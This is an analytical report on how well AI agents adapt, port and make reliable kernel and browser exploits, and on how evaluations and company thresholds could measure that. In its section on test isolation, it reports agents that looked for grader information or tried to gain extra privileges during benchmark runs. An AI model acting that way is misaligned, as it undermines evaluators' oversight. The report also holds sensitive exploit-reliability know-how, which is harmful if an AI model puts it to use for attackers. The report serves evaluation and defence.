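Adapting to renamed code is a little like updating a changed address in a kernel exploit, since the plan stays the same and only the details change. Finding a new route to the flaw is closer to the STAR Labs intern's task of redesigning an exploit for one more Pixel phone. No agent in the benchmark completed more than 38% of the tasks that required a new route. The human researchers had completed all 127 within an hour each, because the benchmark included only versions that they had successfully ported the exploit to.

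Agents cost about 40 cents per attempt on average. When the researchers withheld the original exploit and the description of its environment from one agent, its success rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. A vendor with a collection of working exploits could therefore gain more from agents than a newcomer with only a list of flaws.

No agent can adapt an exploit to a version that doesn't contain the flaw. In an early trial with ten flaws, the researchers adapted an exploit to the version just before the listed range in about 62% of cases, but to the tenth version back in only 6%. Most of the more distant versions seemed unaffected.

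Shehada and Qian's agent succeeded at every port it tried, but it was adapting its own exploits, mostly to closely related builds, and could spend far more on each. Web applications also lack the memory problems that make kernel exploits unreliable, so *CrossPloit* is better evidence of how agents adapt code than of how dependable the adapted exploits would be. Several of the models *CrossPloit* tested were no longer the strongest when it came out, and each had only one attempt per task.

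### An agent that got stuck

Calif reports that its researchers, with help from Mythos Preview throughout, found two flaws in macOS on 25 April 2026 and had a working kernel exploit by 1 May. The exploit ran on a real computer with Apple's M5 chip and targeted one specific build of macOS 26.4.1.

Calif then challenged others to exploit the same kind of target. Suiche (2026) published *Calif MIE, Part I*, an agent's own account of its attempt. The agent used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and worked for 43 hours over five days on a virtual machine running macOS 26.5.2. Suiche reviewed its progress but didn't make the technical decisions. The agent found a way to write to kernel memory, checked this in three independent ways, and worked out where KASLR had placed the kernel on nine separate boots. It never gained full control of the machine.

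The agent was delayed because it needed an address that leaked only when memory happened to contain useful data left by other programs. A busy physical computer often has plenty of this data, but the quiet virtual machine usually had none. The agent spent two days on the problem and found that one of its own tools had been making it worse. It described the gap to watch as "knowing when a problem is deterministic and when it's dice", and wrote that it had been slow to accept that some starts would fail.

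That would be a serious weakness in an agent responsible for making an exploit reliable, which requires telling bad luck from bad design. But this is one attempt by one model, and the agent is describing its own failure. Calif's team had expert researchers, a stronger model and real hardware, and any of these could explain its success, so comparing it with the agent isn't a clean test of humans against AI.

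### Attackers' own use of AI

All of these cases come from researchers and AI companies, so they show what agents can do for an attacker, not what attackers have done with them. Humans probably did nearly all the work on the older exploits that researchers have recovered. For example, Google had captured the first parts of Coruna by February 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 still had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own, according to Carlini and colleagues.

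AI could have helped with newer campaigns, such as the one Sekoia discovered in October 2026. But a tool's support for several phones and browsers isn't evidence that it did, since people were building such tools long before AI could help.

A group could have an AI model write its spyware but buy the exploit from someone else, so finding AI-written spyware on a phone would be almost no evidence of whether AI had made the exploit more reliable. Better evidence would be an AI company's record of a user asking a model to stop an exploit from crashing on a particular build, or an attacker's own test logs.

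### Is the remaining work suited to agents?

One view is that agents are almost ideal for this work. Making an exploit dependable mostly means running it, finding out why it failed, changing something and running it again. The agent can see immediately whether each attempt succeeded or crashed. Xiao and colleagues made this feedback even clearer by configuring their Windows machine to crash at once when a program triggered a memory error. Carlini and colleagues argue that defences that make exploitation tedious but not impossible may become much weaker, because models get through tedious steps quickly. Calif counts repeated tuning among the tasks that agents do best.

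The evidence suggests that AI systems can make an exploit dependable and portable for targets they can test. Calif's Chrome exploit is the strongest example. Shehada and Qian's agent also reworked five kernel exploits that did poorly at first.

But measuring reliability takes many runs, because one run shows only whether the exploit worked that time. Suppose an agent tries 50 small changes to an exploit that works 90% of the time, and none of them makes any difference. If it runs each version ten times, about 17 of the 50 will work every time. If the agent keeps one of these and reports 100% reliability, it will be wrong, because that version still works only 90% of the time. Telling a 90% exploit from a 95% one takes more than 400 runs of each. Agents can do this overnight on virtual machines if someone tells them to, and it's sensible to test the final version separately, as Calif's researchers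 did.

The opposing view is that the hardest part of the work happens on machines the agent can't observe. A vendor's exploit has to run on phones with different chips, drivers, workloads and updates. In the BlueKeep case, more careful tuning on the same test machines wouldn't have shown why the exploit crashed real ones.

This is a strong objection to the idea that anyone with a good model could match a spyware vendor, but a weaker one to the idea that vendors could automate the work themselves. A vendor can buy the phones and connect an agent to them. If one run takes three minutes, including a restart, a single phone can complete 300 runs in 15 hours, and 50 phones can run at the same time. Vendors may also have logs from customers' systems, like those in Intellexa's training video, and an agent could read them as easily as an employee could. The obstacle in these cases is access to phones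 and logs, which a more capable model doesn't provide.

Once an exploit is reliable, even vendors learn little from its use in the field. An exploit that works 99% of the time has a 37% chance of never failing in 100 attacks, and one that works 98% of the time has a 13% chance. A perfect record over 100 attacks therefore barely distinguishes the two, although the second fails twice as often. Each failure may also come from a different phone, and the log may not show the cause. An agent could investigate every failure carefully and still have too few to learn from.

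## How could an evaluation measure this work, and would the result matter?

An evaluation could measure reliability and portability with existing methods, probably for less than it costs to have an agent write the exploits. Stealth and maintenance over time are much harder to score. How useful the results would be for judging danger depends on the attacker, because crashes matter a great deal to a government spying on one person but much less to a criminal attacking thousands of machines.

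### Testing the finished exploit

The evaluator first has to separate writing an exploit from testing it. The agent works until it submits one finished exploit or runs out of budget. The evaluator then freezes that exploit, for instance by recording its hash, as Google does in kernelCTF. In ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley let agents keep credit from earlier programs so that they could develop primitives separately before combining them. A reliability test has to score one complete program instead.

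Next, the evaluator runs the exploit many times, each time on a freshly started machine, some idle and others busy. Each run ends in one of four ways: success, clean failure, kernel panic, or an abort by the exploit's own code. Publishing all four counts would prevent anyone from reporting panics as clean failures or omitting the phones on which the exploit aborted.

The number of attempts an evaluation allows should match the threat. Someone who sends a link to a wary target may get only one attempt, so a test of that threat should count only the first. Police who have the phone can try again after every restart, as the Serbian authorities apparently did, so a test of that threat should allow retries and record how many the exploit needed.

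Some of the test machines should be patched. In their Firefox test, Xiao and colleagues counted an exploit only if it read a secret on the vulnerable version and not on the patched one, which confirmed that it used the right flaw. In a reliability test, patched machines would also show what happens when an attacker misjudges the target's software version. The best exploit would detect the patch and stop, while a poor one might cause a kernel panic.

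The agent must not be able to reach the test machines. Lee and Brumley audited 615 runs and found 19 serious cases in which agents looked for information about the grader or tried to gain extra privileges. None of these attempts earned credit, but in a portability test, an agent that discovered which builds the evaluator had chosen could tailor its exploit to them.

### How many runs are enough?

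Ten runs are enough to show that an exploit is very unreliable, but not to confirm that it is very reliable. An exploit with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of succeeding in at least nine of ten runs, and one with a true rate of 95% has a 91% chance. With 100 runs and a pass mark of 90 successes, the weaker exploit has a 0.6% chance of passing and the stronger one 99%.

Claims of near-perfect reliability take more runs to support. If an exploit works 99% of the time, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. So 299 successes in a row support the claim that an exploit is at least 99% reliable, with 95% confidence. The table shows how many runs an evaluator needs if the exploit fails once or twice.

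| Reliability to be shown | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The evaluator has to decide beforehand how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. Restarting the count after every failure would give a mediocre exploit many chances to pass.

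Reliable exploits often fail such a test. An exploit that works 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The chance is 22% for one that works 99.5% of the time and 74% for one that works 99.9% of the time. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that an exploit is less than 99% reliable, and evaluators should publish the counts as well as the pass-or-fail result.

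The same arithmetic applies to crashes. If 299 runs produce no kernel panic, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the panic rate is at most 1%, even if the exploit failed cleanly in many of them. This may be the more useful result for an attacker who can retry.

### Testing many builds

Testing an exploit 299 times on each of 50 builds takes 14,950 runs. At three minutes per run, one machine would need 31 days, and 50 machines would need 15 hours. Testing 20 exploits this way would take about 15,000 machine-hours. At an assumed price of 10 cents an hour for a virtual machine, that would cost about $1,500, less than the $1,692 in model fees that Shehada and Qian spent per verified exploit. This estimate leaves out staff time, but an AI company could clearly afford repeated runs on virtual machines.

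An evaluator who only wants to know how often the exploit would work on a randomly chosen phone can use a smaller test. The evaluator makes 299 random draws from a list of builds, weighting each build by the number of phones that run it, and runs the exploit once per draw. If all 299 runs succeed, they support a success rate of at least 99% across the population of phones. This design is poor at explaining failures, because a single failed run could be due to the build or to bad luck.

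Running the exploit many times on a few builds can't replace this test. Suppose all builds are equally common and an exploit never works on 10% of them. If an evaluator picks ten builds at random and runs the exploit 30 times on each, there is a 35% chance that the exploit can work on all ten. It could then succeed in all 300 runs, and the evaluator would miss the problem.

Some of the builds should be ones the agent never saw. Scores would probably fall on these, since kernel exploits often have to be tailored to each build, as *ExploitGym* notes. But vendors normally have an easier task, because they can obtain most of the builds they want to support. A second test should therefore give the agent the new builds and record how much time and money it needs to port the exploit.

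### What is hard to score automatically

Stealth is hard to score because an automatic test can look only for known traces. An evaluator could compare a phone's logs, files and settings before and after each run, or use current forensic tools, but a clean result would show only that these checks found nothing. Kaspersky, for example, had to write a new tool to check phones for Operation Triangulation.

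In a slower test, human investigators would receive a mix of attacked and untouched phones and try to pick out the attacked ones. If they did no better than chance, that would be good evidence of stealth against those investigators in the time they had. It wouldn't show what a different laboratory might find a year later.

Portability and reliability are also harder to measure on phones than on servers, because virtual machines can't replace every phone. The 2022 Samsung chain, for example, needed a Mali graphics chip, which an ordinary virtual phone doesn't have. To test on physical phones, evaluators would need equipment that restarts them after a panic and returns them to the same state. Phone makers often block phones from going back to an older build after an update, so evaluators would also have to collect phones with old builds and stop them from updating.

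Maintenance is slow to measure. An evaluator could replay a year of past updates, releasing each one to the agent on its original date in a simulated calendar, and calculate the share of days on which the agent had a working exploit. If a phone's maker fixed the exploited flaw every six months and the agent took two weeks to find and exploit another, it would score about 92%. However, the agent may remember old patches from its training. Testing it on new updates as they come out avoids this problem but takes a year, and the model's developer will probably have replaced it by then.

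### Could the test train better attackers?

A program that scores exploits for dependability could also train a model to write dependable exploits. Lee and Brumley observe that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks to supply rewards in training, and they designed ExploitBench so that the same environment can be used for both evaluation and training. Under a rule that requires only one success, training does not reward a model for improving an exploit that has already passed. If the reward rose with the success rate and fell with every panic, training would push the model towards the engineering that a spyware vendor needs.

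Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the test machines private, accepting one submission per exploit and returning only a score. A single score for each finished exploit is much less useful for training than a grader that a model can query thousands of times. Evaluators can also publish only totals, such as the number of exploits out of 20 that reached 99% on unseen builds. Outsiders then can't check the results, so an independent auditor would need to see the exploits and logs.

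Restricted testing of this kind has a precedent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) commits the company to working with government agencies and selected safety organisations on tests of Astra, and to recommending security controls to outside testers. The precautions require substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation for all cyber-related work, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

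The safest first step may be to rerun exploits that agents have already written. Running each of the eight Windows exploits from Xiao and colleagues' study 299 times, or 2,392 runs in total, would take about five days on one machine at three minutes per run. These reruns would require no new work from a model and no new training environment, and they would give the first good estimate of how often a set of AI-written Windows kernel exploits works.

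None of these precautions would stop a determined developer, because running a program repeatedly and counting its crashes is simple. A spyware vendor with phones and exploits could build its own grader. Keeping an evaluation private mainly denies a ready-made tool to people with fewer resources. It also wouldn't stop an AI company from training on its own evaluation. Only the company's rules, or an auditor with access to its training data, could prevent that.

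A reliability score would also help defenders decide what to fix first, by showing which flaws allow dependable exploits. *ExploitGym* argues that exploit generation can help them judge which flaws are most serious, and current judgements need improvement. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws in Xiao and colleagues' Windows test. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control of the machine through one rated "unlikely". An automatic stealth score would help defenders less, and using it as a training reward would directly teach a model to hide its traces.

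### What the companies' thresholds name

AI companies publish thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. If these thresholds required reliability, measuring it could change how a company treats a model. But OpenAI's thresholds can take effect without any measured success rate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High level before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can either develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

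"Functional" implies that the exploits work but sets no success rate. "Many" refers to the range of targets, but a model could satisfy it by writing a separate exploit for each system rather than one tool that works on many builds.

OpenAI applied this definition to Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and, separately, combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control. Both results fit the definition whether the chains worked every time or only occasionally.

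OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to naming the qualities vendors need. Its examples for the middle of three cyber tiers include long, stealthy campaigns and "consistency in operations to scale damage or avoid discovery". These examples describe whole operations and give no success rate for an exploit. The top tier uses nearly the same definition as Critical, and neither its definition nor its examples mention stealth or consistency.

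OpenAI might act on a single success because its Preparedness Framework treats what a model achieves in one round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools or methods may draw out more. That is a sensible reason to add safeguards early, but it isn't evidence that the model already matches a spyware vendor. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

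The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers, so any reliability requirement would belong there.

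METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Google DeepMind as one of nine companies with capability thresholds in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company can have a threshold without having a reliability standard, as OpenAI's example shows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds are difficult to set and evaluate.

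### Does the gap change the risk?

People who think benchmark scores overstate elite capability see the bottleneck as turning an exploit into a dependable product. An agent that exploits a flaw once has not shown that it can attack a stranger's phone without crashing it, or keep doing so after the next update. Even the NSA needed years to make EternalBlue stable. Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited zero-days in mobile devices, which suggests that finding flaws is becoming less of an obstacle. If so, dependable engineering and access to real phones may account for more of a vendor's remaining advantage.

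Others reply that most attackers don't need to meet a spyware vendor's standard. The BlueKeep criminals, for example, used an exploit that often crashed its targets. An exploit that works on half of 10,000 servers compromises 5,000 of them, and raising its success rate to 99% would less than double that number.

For N-days, speed can matter more than reliability. Suppose 10,000 machines have a flaw on the day its patch comes out, and 90% of them install the patch within two weeks. An exploit that works half the time compromises 5,000 machines if the attacker uses it on the first day. One that works 99% of the time but takes two weeks to perfect compromises only 990.

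Xiao and colleagues' results make the first strategy more plausible. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update-management service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any of those devices received the update. But the exploits need an existing account on the machine, so they couldn't spread between computers on their own.

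Crashes can also cause harm. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial control systems are often slow to receive patches. A failed attack that restarts a hospital's equipment could hurt someone even though the attacker gains nothing.

But mass attacks sometimes benefit from a vendor's or government's engineering. The WannaCry ransomware spread with EternalBlue in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and Coruna also reached criminals as a finished product. If agents could do this work cheaply, criminals wouldn't have to wait for a leak. Reliability and portability therefore affect the scale of mass attacks, even though criminals can manage without them.

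Much of the disagreement arises because people have different attacks in mind. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers start with specific models of how harm could occur and derive test tasks from them. For spyware, the task might be a single attempt on an unfamiliar phone, followed by a forensic examination. For ransomware, it might be the number of unpatched machines an agent could take over within a week of a patch's release. A low score on the first task would be weak evidence that the agent would do badly on the second.

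Either task would measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, which may be far more than the public can get from it. When *ExploitGym* turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. Those tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show how well the filters resist someone trying to get around them. *ExploitGym* also warns against treating the unreliability of today's agents as a lasting guarantee of safety.

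AI could also make reliability less valuable to vendors. In the earlier example of a vendor with a €3 million exploit chain, the break-even success rate was about 77%. If agents cut the cost of a replacement chain to €300,000, the break-even rate falls to 25%. Vendors would still worry about public exposure and angry customers, but some might choose to use cheaper exploits that crash more often.
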